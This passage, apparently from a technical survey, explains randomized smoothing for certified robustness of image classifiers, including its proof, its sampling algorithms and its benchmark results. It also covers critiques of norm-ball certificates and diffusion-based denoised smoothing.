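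The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier f, so f can have any size and any kind of layer, including the attention layers that are hard to handle with bound propagation and Lipschitz networks.

The proof for two classes, A and B, has five steps:

1. Fix a change δ. The noisy copies of the altered input are centred on x + δ, and g still returns A if f returns A on more than half of them. The only known fact about f is that it returns A on at least a share pA of the noisy copies centred on x.

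2. Among all classifiers consistent with that fact, look for the one that returns A least often around x + δ. For any point z, the noise density centred on x + δ divided by the density centred on x is exp((2δᵀ(z − x) − ‖δ‖²)/(2σ²)). This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst classifier returns A where the ratio is lowest. If a classifier returned A in a region with a higher ratio instead, one could swap that region for one with a lower ratio that is equally likely around x. The vote at x would stay the same, and A would lose votes at x + δ. (Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.) The worst case is therefore a linear classifier, whose flat boundary lies at right angles to δ.

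3. In the direction of δ, the noise around x is normal with standard deviation σ. For A's side of the boundary to contain exactly a share pA of the noise, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x.

4. At x + δ, the centre of the noise is closer to that boundary by ‖δ‖. A's share of the vote is therefore Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

5. This share is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the certified radius.

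For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and pA is 0.84. The worst-case boundary is then about 0.5 away from x. A change of length 0.3 towards it leaves A with Φ(1 − 0.6), or about 66% of the vote, and a change of length 0.5 reduces A's share to about half. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ) on any rival's share. A stays ahead as long as its lowest possible share is above that limit, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the general formula.

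In the proof, only the noise along the direction of the attacker's change matters, and its standard deviation is σ. The certified radius is therefore nowhere near the noise's total ℓ2 length, which is about 194 for a 224 × 224 colour image at σ = 0.5. That total length is much greater than a change of length 1, which fits Cohen and colleagues' suggestion to picture the noise as drowning out the attacker's change.

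The bound is tight when pA and pB add up to at most 1 and nothing else is known about f. For every change longer than R, some base classifier has exactly these vote shares at x but gives a smoothed classifier that changes its answer, so no formula could certify a larger radius from the same information. It also follows that Gaussian noise protects against exactly an ℓ2 ball, and other noise distributions suit other norms.

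A particular smoothed classifier can still be far more robust than its certificate guarantees. Suppose the input is a single number, σ is 1, and f returns B between −0.61 and 0.61 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, about 46% of noisy copies fall in B's interval, so A wins narrowly and the certified radius is only 0.1. But B's share is highest at x = 0, so g returns A for every input and its true radius is unlimited. Certifying a larger radius would require knowing more about f than its vote shares, and smoothing avoids that kind of analysis.

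*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof that connects smoothing with Lipschitz networks. For each class c, let p_c(x) be the share of noisy copies of x on which f returns c. For any f, the function σΦ⁻¹(p_c(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A change of length r can therefore lower A's value by at most r and raise B's by at most r, so A stays ahead while r is less than R, which is half the gap between them. Averaging over noise thus produces a slowly changing function from any network, without the restrictions that a Lipschitz network has to place on every layer.

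### Estimating the vote by sampling

Nobody can compute the exact vote shares of a neural network under noise, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from samples. They give two algorithms, PREDICT for classifying an input and CERTIFY for finding a radius.

PREDICT runs f on n noisy copies of the input x and counts the votes for each class. It then applies the test for whether a coin is fair to check whether the top class's lead over the runner-up could plausibly be luck. If luck is implausible, it returns the top class, and otherwise it abstains. The chance that it returns a class other than the true winner g(x) is at most the permitted failure chance. With 100 copies, two classes in the running and a permitted failure chance of 0.001, PREDICT needs a vote of at least 67 to 33 to return an answer.

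CERTIFY uses two separate batches of noise. It first runs f on a small batch, typically 100 noisy copies of the input, only to guess the top class. It then runs f on a large batch, typically 100,000 copies, and counts how often that class comes up. Using the same batch for both would bias the result, because a class that leads partly by luck has an inflated count in that batch. From the second count, CERTIFY calculates a lower confidence bound on pA and sets pB to 1 − pA. This loses little in practice, because most of the remaining votes usually go to one other class. If the bound on pA is above one half, CERTIFY returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA). Otherwise it abstains.

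Suppose σ is 0.5, 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies give the guessed class, and the permitted failure probability is 0.001. The observed share is 0.99, and the lower confidence bound is about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. If only 80,000 copies had agreed, the radius would have been about 0.41, and with 60,000, about 0.12. The radius depends heavily on how consistently the base classifier gives the same class, and it is very small when that class wins only a bare majority.

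The certificate applies to g, the ideal classifier that counts infinitely many votes, but users run PREDICT. Within the certified radius, an attacker cannot change g's answer but may be able to bring the vote so close to a tie that PREDICT usually abstains. Abstaining avoids a wrong answer, but it could still do harm in a system that has to act on every input. Cohen and colleagues note that one could certify a smaller radius within which the winning class keeps a clear lead.

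### The ImageNet results of 2019

Cohen and colleagues tested smoothing on 500 ImageNet images with a standard 50-layer network as the base classifier. They trained a separate network for each of three noise levels. The table shows the share of images each smoothed classifier got right, and the share it both got right and certified at various ℓ2 radii.

| Noise level σ | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
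|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

At the time, no other kind of certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet images, and PixelDP had certified only much smaller radii. Lipschitz networks have since reached ImageNet too, and smoothing has improved greatly, so these figures are now of historical interest. But later papers still use the theorem, the two algorithms and the same radii.

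Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a graphics card of that period, while PREDICT took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies per image. At σ = 0.25, PREDICT classified 65% of images correctly and abstained on 12%, most of which g would have misclassified.

A comparison on CIFAR-10 supports the argument for leaving the network unconstrained. The strongest deterministic ℓ2 method in the comparison used a small network trained to have good provable bounds. When Cohen and colleagues smoothed a network of the same design, it had higher certified accuracy than the deterministic method at all but the smallest radii. Smoothing a larger network, which the deterministic method could not have handled, gave higher certified accuracy at every radius. They attribute the small network's result to certified training, which had driven many of the weights in the deterministic method's network to zero.

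### Training the base classifier

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is only useful if f is accurate on noisy images. An ordinary network is not, because heavily noisy images look very different from its training data. Lecuyer and colleagues found that certified accuracy fell almost to zero when they trained without noise.

The simplest remedy is to add fresh Gaussian noise to every training image. Cohen and colleagues got the best results when they used the same σ for training and certification, and too little training noise was worse than too much. Li and colleagues instead used stability training, which also penalises a network for giving different outputs on the noisy and clean versions of an image. In their tests, this worked better than training on noisy images alone.

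Salman and colleagues went further and trained on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, a method they named SmoothAdv. For each training image, it works as follows:

1. Draw a few noise samples, between one and eight.
2. Add each sample to the image, run the network on all the noisy copies, and average the probabilities that it gives to the correct class.
3. Change the image by a small step of gradient descent that lowers this average, and repeat for several steps within an ℓ2 limit.
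4. Add the same noise samples to the altered image and train the network to classify the results correctly.

The order of averaging in the second step matters. An earlier attack by Cohen and colleagues calculated a loss for each noisy copy and then averaged the losses. With a logarithmic loss, lowering the correct class's probability on one copy from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises that average a lot, even though the classifier already mislabels the copy. Averaging the probabilities first directs the attack towards copies whose predicted class can still change.

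SmoothAdv leaves the certification procedure unchanged, so its certificates are just as valid and any improvement comes from a better base classifier. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0. Clean accuracy sometimes fell slightly. Ordinary adversarial training gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv because it prepares the base classifier for worst-case changes to a clean image, not for noisy copies of an altered one.

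SmoothAdv can also be roughly compared with the interval-based methods. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ change of 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.435, so an ℓ2 certificate of that radius covers it. The best SmoothAdv model reached 68.2% certified accuracy and 86.2% clean accuracy. MTL-IBP, the best interval-based method at 2/255, reached 64.41% certified and 78.82% clean accuracy. Smoothing had some advantages in this comparison, because its certificates are probabilistic and some of the SmoothAdv models were trained on extra images. The interval-based methods did better at 8/255, where the required ℓ2 radius is 1.74. They certified about 35% of images, while SmoothAdv certified about 25% at radius 1.75.

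### Why one noise level cannot serve every radius

In the ImageNet table, the classifier with σ = 0.25 has the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.5 but zero at radius 1.0. The drop to zero comes from sampling. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image receive the same label, CERTIFY cannot establish that pA is 1, because different noise might have produced a few copies with other labels. The highest lower bound it can return is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. At σ = 0.25, no image can therefore have a certified radius above about 0.95, however good the base classifier is.

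Raising σ increases the largest radius that can be certified, but the added noise hides more of the image. At σ = 1.0, the smoothed classifier can certify radii up to about 3.8, but it classifies only 44% of clean images correctly. Users who want certificates at radius 3.0 therefore have to accept many more mistakes on clean images.

The best noise level also differs from one image to the next. A picture with a large, distinctive object may remain recognisable under heavy noise, while one whose class depends on fine detail may not. Choosing σ separately for each input would therefore make sense, but a careless choice invalidates the proof. The theorem compares votes at x and x + δ under the same noise, and if σ depends on the input, an attacker's change may alter the noise level as well as the image.

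Another one-dimensional example shows how the certificate can fail when σ depends on the input. Suppose f returns A between −1 and 1, and B everywhere else. At x = 0 with σ = 0.25, nearly all noisy copies fall inside A's interval, and the theorem gives a radius of about 0.96. Now suppose the rule for choosing σ switches to σ = 2 for inputs of 0.1 and above. At x = 0.1, only about 38% of noisy copies fall inside the interval, so the prediction changes to B, even though this input is well within the supposed certified radius of 0.96.

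*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) notes that several schemes for fitting the noise to the input have no theoretical guarantees. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) describes other schemes that have valid proofs but awkward restrictions. Some store a region of constant noise level σ around each test image, so the answer for one image can depend on which images came before. Another lets σ vary continuously, but its proof holds only if the variation is very slight. Multiscale tries several noise levels and keeps the largest one that yields a certificate, even when a smaller one would give a larger certified radius.

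Sun and colleagues showed that the noise level σ only has to be constant near the input x for a certificate to hold. Suppose the rule picks the same σ everywhere within a distance R_σ of x, and ordinary smoothing with this σ certifies a radius R_c. Within the smaller of these two distances, the classifier behaves exactly like one with a fixed σ, so the original theorem applies. They also checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

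It remains to prove that the choice of σ is constant nearby. Choosing among a few noise levels is itself a classification problem, so Sun and colleagues smooth that choice as well. Their method has two stages:

1. A small network, the variance estimator, picks a noise level from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Smoothing this network with a fixed σ of 1.0 gives a certified radius R_σ for the choice.
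2. The main classifier votes on noisy copies of the input at the chosen level, which gives a certified radius R_c for the answer.

The final radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c. Either stage can fail by chance, and the two failure probabilities add up, so each stage gets half of the permitted 0.001. This split reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.290 to 2.288 when σ = 1.0 and 99% of 100,000 copies agree.

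To train the estimator, they calculated an approximate certified radius for each training image at each noise level, using 100 noisy copies per level. The training labels reflect the size of these radii, so choosing a level nearly as good as the best counts as a small mistake. They then fine-tuned the main classifier at the levels the estimator chose.

The base classifiers use denoised smoothing, in which a diffusion model removes the noise before an ordinary network classifies the image. The table gives certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, with 10,000 noisy copies per certificate. The classifiers with a fixed σ used an existing network without fine-tuning, while Multiscale and Dual Randomized Smoothing each involved some fine-tuning.

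| Method | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 1.75 | Radius 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 19.54% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 14.49% | 7.32% | 2.15% |
| Multiscale | 76.51% | 39.15% | 28.46% | 15.95% | 7.91% | 2.34% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 70.53% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 17.84% | 8.83% | 3.14% |

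Dual Randomized Smoothing beats Multiscale at every radius shown, though not on clean accuracy. It also beats the fixed σ of 1.0 in every column, so it can certify large radii without giving up nearly as much accuracy at small ones. But for any single radius up to 1.25, a fixed σ chosen for that radius does better. At radius 0.5, for instance, a fixed σ of 0.25 certifies almost 12 points more. This is partly because the estimator sometimes picks the wrong level, and sometimes its own radius is the smaller of the two.

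The ImageNet results are less favourable to Dual Randomized Smoothing. With a choice between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, it certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at radius 1.0, compared with 55.8% and 41.0% for Multiscale. But a classifier with a fixed σ of 0.5 and no fine-tuning certified 64.4% and 52.4%, and had higher clean accuracy. At radius 2.0, where that classifier certifies nothing, Dual Randomized Smoothing certified 17.0%, compared with 24.0% for a fixed σ of 1.0 and 25.2% for Multiscale.

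The second vote also slows certification, which took an average of 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing on the same hardware. Training on ImageNet requires more computation still. Finding the best noise level for the training images took 42 hours on 128 graphics processors.

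## The case against relying on norm-ball certificates

Interval bounds, Lipschitz constants and votes over noisy copies all certify a network's prediction over the same kind of set, a norm ball around the input. Critics object that this is the wrong set, because the distance between pixel values doesn't match how different two images look to people or the kinds of changes attackers make. They also object that the networks researchers can certify are much less accurate than the best networks they cannot certify.

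### Pixel distance and what people see

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, points out that norms can both overstate and understate how much an image has changed to a human viewer. A slight rotation or shift is almost invisible but large in norm, while removing a few important edges can change what an image shows and yet may be small in norm. Norms count every pixel equally, although edges and salient regions matter more to people.

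Suppose a handwritten 1 is a white bar on a black background, 20 pixels tall and 3 wide. Moving the bar sideways by one pixel turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black pixels white. The ℓ∞ change is 1, the largest possible, and the ℓ2 change is √40, or about 6.3. Researchers usually certify MNIST networks for ℓ∞ changes of 0.1 or 0.3, so this shift falls far outside the certificates.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the opposite failure. The paper shows two altered versions of an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball. One looks almost the same as the original, at an ℓ2 distance of 24.3. The other is slightly closer, at 23.2, but the tennis ball has gone and a strawberry remains. Any ℓ2 ball around the original that contains the first version therefore also contains the second.

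### Certificates that guarantee a wrong answer

A classifier can be too insensitive to changes in its input, as well as too sensitive. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that one could change the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations. Their 2019 paper argues that training for norm robustness can make this insensitivity worse.

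That paper illustrates this with a toy classifier, which turns every pixel of an MNIST digit brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black before a network reads it. Most pixels start close to 0 or 1, so ℓ∞ changes below 0.5 rarely affect the filtered image, and the classifier is very robust to them. But an attacker can turn a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes with a brightness just under 0.5. The filter deletes these strokes, so the classifier still returns 1 even though a person sees a 4.

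*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) makes a general argument against relying on norm-ball certificates. For an image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that alters its true label. If a classifier is robust only up to a radius below ε*(x), it may still fail on harmless changes with a larger norm, such as shifting a digit. If its certified radius is above ε*(x), the ball contains an image with a different true label, and the certificate guarantees that the classifier gets that image wrong.

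A better distance would avoid the dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect one is as hard as classification. If a distance always placed images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels, one could label any new image correctly by comparing it with one example from each class and copying the label of the nearest. Perceptual metrics, which aim to match human judgements of similarity, can therefore only approximate such a distance until someone solves classification.

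To find out whether real certificates have this problem, Tramèr and colleagues looked for ways to alter digits so that people would label them differently. For each of 100 random MNIST test digits, a program rotated, shifted and resized training digits of other classes, found a close match, and moved the test digit towards it as far as the radius allowed. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it chose the same new label.

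| ℓ∞ limit | Made by | Successful alterations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The labels of unaltered digits were not in doubt, since all the raters agreed on 98 out of 100.

They then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the program's 100 digits at that radius, the network returned the original label 96% of the time, roughly in line with its certificates, but its labels matched the people's on only 63%. On the handmade digits, its labels matched theirs on 12%. The network made these errors because it kept the original label, even though the proof was correct.

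The results also cast doubt on the usual MNIST test at radius 0.3. About 95% of the test digits had a certificate from at least one of Mao and colleagues' six certified networks. If, as the program's results suggest, roughly a fifth of digits have a neighbour within 0.3 that people would relabel, many of those certificates must cover images of a different digit.

Reducing the radius does not fully solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained to resist ℓ∞ changes below 0.1 agreed with people on the relabelled digits less often than an undefended network did. They suggest that networks learn to rely on crude features because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned. The number of bright pixels, for example, predicts an 8 fairly well and is hard for an attacker to alter. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but networks trained against large changes still did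 worse than the undefended one.

It is less clear how much this matters for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image test on which anyone had achieved robustness to large changes. In one of their ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an ℓ2 change of 19, while Cohen and colleagues certified few images even at radius 3. But an ℓ2 change of 3 can erase a small, faint object, such as one that covers 300 pixels and differs from its background by a tenth of the brightness range in each of the three colour channels (√(900 × 0.01) = 3).

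On CIFAR-10, they cite a study in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255, about three times the usual radius of 8/255, reliably fooled human labellers. Even the usual radius may be too large for some images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) describes a CIFAR-10 study in which robust accuracy was expected to level off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people. For photographs, then, the invariance argument mostly limits how far researchers can usefully increase the radius, and does not show that most current certificates cover mislabelled images.

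### Attackers who need not stay close

The norm ball also assumes that an attacker starts from a given image and must stay near it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, compared this assumption with the constraints on real attackers. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to evade a copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate obvious cropping. A spammer can compose an image from scratch and so has no original to stay close to. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would need to make imperceptible changes.

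They also question the standard example of a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car. An attacker could more easily cover the sign or knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Designers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because signs sometimes blow over in the wind.

Gilmer and colleagues took an MNIST network that had withstood many attacks within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 and tested it against attacks not limited to that radius. Changing only background pixels left every digit readable but reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a random straight line across a digit took a median of six tries to cause a mistake. The network had no certificate, but a certificate at radius 0.3 would not have covered these changes.

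Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that an altered image outside the ball around the original can also receive a certificate. They made large but natural-looking changes to images, and certified classifiers mislabelled the results while issuing certificates that were still formally true.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, explain how a certificate can apply to a wrong prediction. If an attacker has already altered a photograph so that the classifier mislabels it, the nearest input with a different prediction may be one that the classifier gets right. The certificate then guarantees that smaller changes won't correct the mistake. Certificates can also help attackers by showing them where not to search, so Cullen and colleagues recommend that only trusted users see the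 certificates.

Attackers may also choose a different norm. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees protection against ℓ∞ changes only up to about 2.3/255.

### Small changes as a minimum requirement

In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) acknowledge that no norm can reproduce human perception, since how visible a change is depends on the image. They still regard norm robustness as a reasonable minimum, because people often cannot see changes with a small norm. An attacker who can make visible changes can also make invisible ones, so a classifier that fails inside a small norm ball also fails against this stronger attacker.

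This reply holds as long as the radius stays below ε*(x). That distance varies between images, and Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digits much easier to confuse than others. A single radius for a whole test set can therefore be too large for some images and needlessly small for others. Norm robustness may be necessary, but some ways of training for it make networks worse at noticing meaningful changes, as the MNIST results showed.

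Another argument for norm balls is that they make a good first problem because they are easy to test. If every image in a small ball has the same true label, researchers can score any number of altered images without asking people to look at them. Gilmer and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, who helped to introduce the norm-ball test, say its inventors meant it as a toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder ones. But by 2018 the best defences optimised the norm-ball score directly and did not generalise to other kinds of change. Jacobsen and colleagues still call norm robustness a useful but incomplete benchmark.

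A certificate does not cover changes outside its perturbation set, so the value of norm-ball certificates as a first step depends on whether the proof methods also work for other sets. Bound propagation already works for some, and researchers have tried to build certificates around perceptual metrics and perturbation sets learned from data.

Cullen and colleagues argue that partial protection could leave a system less secure than no protection, because people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other safeguards. This is a prediction about users, and they call for research on how the way certificates are presented shapes expectations. Stating the norm and radius with every certificate would address part of the concern, but it would not help an operator who cannot tell whether the certified prediction is correct.

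### What certification costs in accuracy

The other main objection concerns the accuracy of certified networks. The standard comparison is CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The first two rows below come from the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026, and the third from Mao and colleagues.

| Network | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading uncertified network | 93.68% | 73.71% | unknown |
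| Certified network from 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |
| MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

The best certified accuracy in Li and colleagues' survey was slightly higher, at about 40%, but still nearly 34 points below the leading uncertified network.

Little of this gap comes from loose proofs about the certified networks. For both certified networks in the table, certified accuracy almost equals accuracy under attack, so they do misclassify about two thirds of test images, either under attack or without one.

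The true robust accuracy of the leading uncertified network could in principle be anywhere up to 73.71%. Nobody knows a useful lower limit, because verifiers certify almost nothing even on much smaller adversarially trained networks.

Weak proof methods contribute to the gap indirectly, because networks lose accuracy in certified training. In Mao and colleagues' comparison on a small network design, that loss was about 7 points, measured from the 42.48% accuracy under attack that the best adversarial training reached. The other 31 points, from 42.48% to 73.71%, come from differences between two uncertified networks. The network that reached 73.71% is far larger and was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. Weak proof methods may still account for some of those 31 points if they prevent certified networks from benefiting in the same way from greater size and more data.

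Robustness is also hard to achieve when no proof is required. On CIFAR-100, the top network on RobustBench correctly classifies 75.22% of unaltered images but only 42.66% under attack at the same radius.

Low clean accuracy is itself a security problem. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the network misclassifies one. The MTL-IBP network misclassifies about 46% of ordinary images, so an attacker would need about two tries on average, compared with about 16 against the leading uncertified network.

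Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point. He argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers are present. In an example from the same paper, one defence was worth the loss in clean accuracy if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

The same calculation is possible for CIFAR-10. If a share p of inputs comes from attackers, a network's overall accuracy is (1 − p) times its clean accuracy plus p times its accuracy under attack. An ordinary network on RobustBench scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. The leading robust network has higher overall accuracy once p exceeds about 1.5%. For MTL-IBP, the fairer comparison is Mao and colleagues' ordinary network of the same design, which has a clean accuracy of 91.27%. If that network also scores 0%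 under attack, MTL-IBP has higher overall accuracy only when more than half of all inputs come from attackers.

### Attempts to lower the cost

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the norm and the radius. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives 78.1% as the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141, a small radius common in work on Lipschitz networks. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, *VanillaBench* found that some robust but uncertified networks matched or exceeded the clean accuracy of its ordinary reference network, which did not happen in any of its other tests.

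For ℓ∞ perturbations, De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tried to transfer some of the accuracy of uncertified networks to certified ones. The method starts with an adversarially trained "teacher" that has the same architecture as the "student", the network to be certified. The student trains on a certified-training loss plus a penalty equal to the squared difference between its features (the values just before the last layer) on perturbed images and the teacher's features on the clean image. The penalty blends two estimates of the worst case, one from an attack and one from interval bounds, much as MTL-IBP blends two losses.

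De Palma reports significantly better combinations of clean and certified accuracy, and the student networks far surpassed their teachers in certified robustness. The method requires a robust teacher. These results suggest that part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from how certified networks learn rather than from having a proof, although De Palma still describes the loss as significant.

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports higher certified and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the methods in Li and colleagues' survey, at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. On ImageNet, methods that use diffusion models still did better.

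### Whether only proofs can end the cycle

Defenders of certificates argue that the drawbacks are worth accepting because only a proof can end the cycle in which researchers publish defences and others break them. RobustBench shows that the cycle continues. Its standard set of attacks left one 2021 defence with 71.28% accuracy, and an attack transferred from another network reduced this to 64.20%. A stronger attack also lowered the accuracy of the second-placed network from 75.28%, which would have put it first, to 73.10%.

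But plain adversarial training has held up much better against new attacks. Athalye and colleagues measured its accuracy at 47% in 2018, and RobustBench now lists the network from the original paper at 44.04%, so years of better attacks have removed only about three points. A new attack would have to remove nearly 34 points from the leading network to bring it down to the best certified accuracy. A drop that large would be out of line with the record for this kind of defence, though no one can rule it out without a proof.

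For average accuracy at this radius, the uncertified network is therefore the better choice. A certificate can still help an operator who can treat inputs differently, for example by sending some to a person. Cullen and colleagues argue that only a missing certificate is a reliable signal, since a certified prediction may be wrong. With MTL-IBP, flagging every input that lacks a certificate would flag at least 19% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, because the network classifies that share correctly but cannot certify it. The figure would rise to 65% if all the network's wrong predictions also lacked certificates.

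## Does certified accuracy keep rising with larger models and more data?

The leading uncertified network on CIFAR-10 owes part of its lead to its size and to 300 million extra training images. If certified networks benefited as much from size and data, the gap might narrow without better methods of proof. Size has so far hurt bound propagation, because the verifier leaves more images unresolved on larger networks. The evidence for smoothing and for Lipschitz networks is more encouraging but uneven. Many papers change the model, the data and the training method all at once, and few vary only one.

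### Smoothing with pretrained models

Smoothing needs a base classifier that recognises noisy images, which used to require special training. Denoised smoothing, which Hadi Salman and others proposed in 2020, uses a denoiser to clean each noisy copy and an ordinary classifier to label the result. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, including these two models combined. Early denoisers were weak, and the method certified only 33% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues' specially trained classifier.

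Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, did far better by using a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images, and they learn to do this by removing noise. During training, a program mixes a clean image x with Gaussian noise ε,

x_t = √α·x + √(1 − α)·ε,

where α falls as the timestep t rises, so later timesteps are noisier. The model learns to recover x from x_t. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so its noisy copies first need rescaling. Multiplying x + σε by √α gives √α·x + √α·σ·ε, which has the same form as x_t if α·σ² equals 1 − α. The right timestep is therefore the one where

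σ² = (1 − α)/α.

For example, a noise level of 0.5 on the model's pixel scale corresponds to α = 0.8. The program finds the timestep with that α, runs the denoiser once and passes the result to the classifier. Neither model needs further training.

A diffusion model normally generates a picture in hundreds of small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each one. For smoothing, Carlini and colleagues found that a single step worked better. It produces a blurry but mostly faithful picture, while the full process fills in sharp details that may belong to a different object. A multi-step method that adds no fresh noise was even more accurate on CIFAR-10, but it runs the diffusion model 35 times for every noisy copy.

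On ImageNet, they paired a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 305 million. The table compares their certified accuracy on 1,000 test images with the best earlier result at each radius.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier smoothing method | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Pretrained diffusion model and classifier | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

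The 14-point gain at radius 0.5 disappears by radius 1.5, and at radius 3.0 the pretrained models are 10 points behind. Larger radii require more noise. The smoothed classifier gets 82.8% of unaltered images right at σ = 0.25 but only 60.0% at σ = 1.0, the noise level required for a radius of 3.0. Carlini and colleagues suggest that so little of the image survives at this level that the denoiser generates new content, sometimes from another class, and a better classifier cannot recover the original content.

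Their sample size probably also lowered the score at radius 3.0. They used 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of the usual 100,000. At σ = 1.0, an image can be certified at that radius only if at most three of the 10,000 copies get a different label from the rest, whereas with 100,000 copies the limit is about 100.

Another of their experiments helps to explain why general-purpose models do so well. They trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise and tested each as a denoiser at σ = 0.5. The classifier got 60.1% of the denoised images right when the diffusion model had been trained only at that noise level, and 72.3% when it had been trained on the full range. Training on the broader task therefore produced a better denoiser.

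### One network in place of two

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, replaced the denoiser and classifier with a single network. They reasoned that a robust classifier should represent a clean image and its increasingly noisy versions similarly. In pretraining, the network received each image with the same noise pattern at two slightly different strengths. The loss pulled its internal representations of the two versions together and pushed those of different images apart. They then fine-tuned the network with class labels at each noise level. The resulting network classifies a noisy copy in one run.

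They report an average gain of 5.3 points in certified accuracy over earlier diffusion-based methods on ImageNet, with inference requiring 85 times less computation on average. The table shows their results on 500 test images. The first row is their rerun of Carlini and colleagues' method with 10,000 noisy copies per image, while the results in the other two rows used 100,000.

| Model | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 |
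|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model and classifier, rerun | 61.0% | 41.4% | 28.0% | 21.2% | 17.2% |
| Single network, 90 million parameters | 63.0% | 45.6% | 34.8% | 28.0% | 22.6% |
| Single network, 177 million parameters | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | 25.0% |

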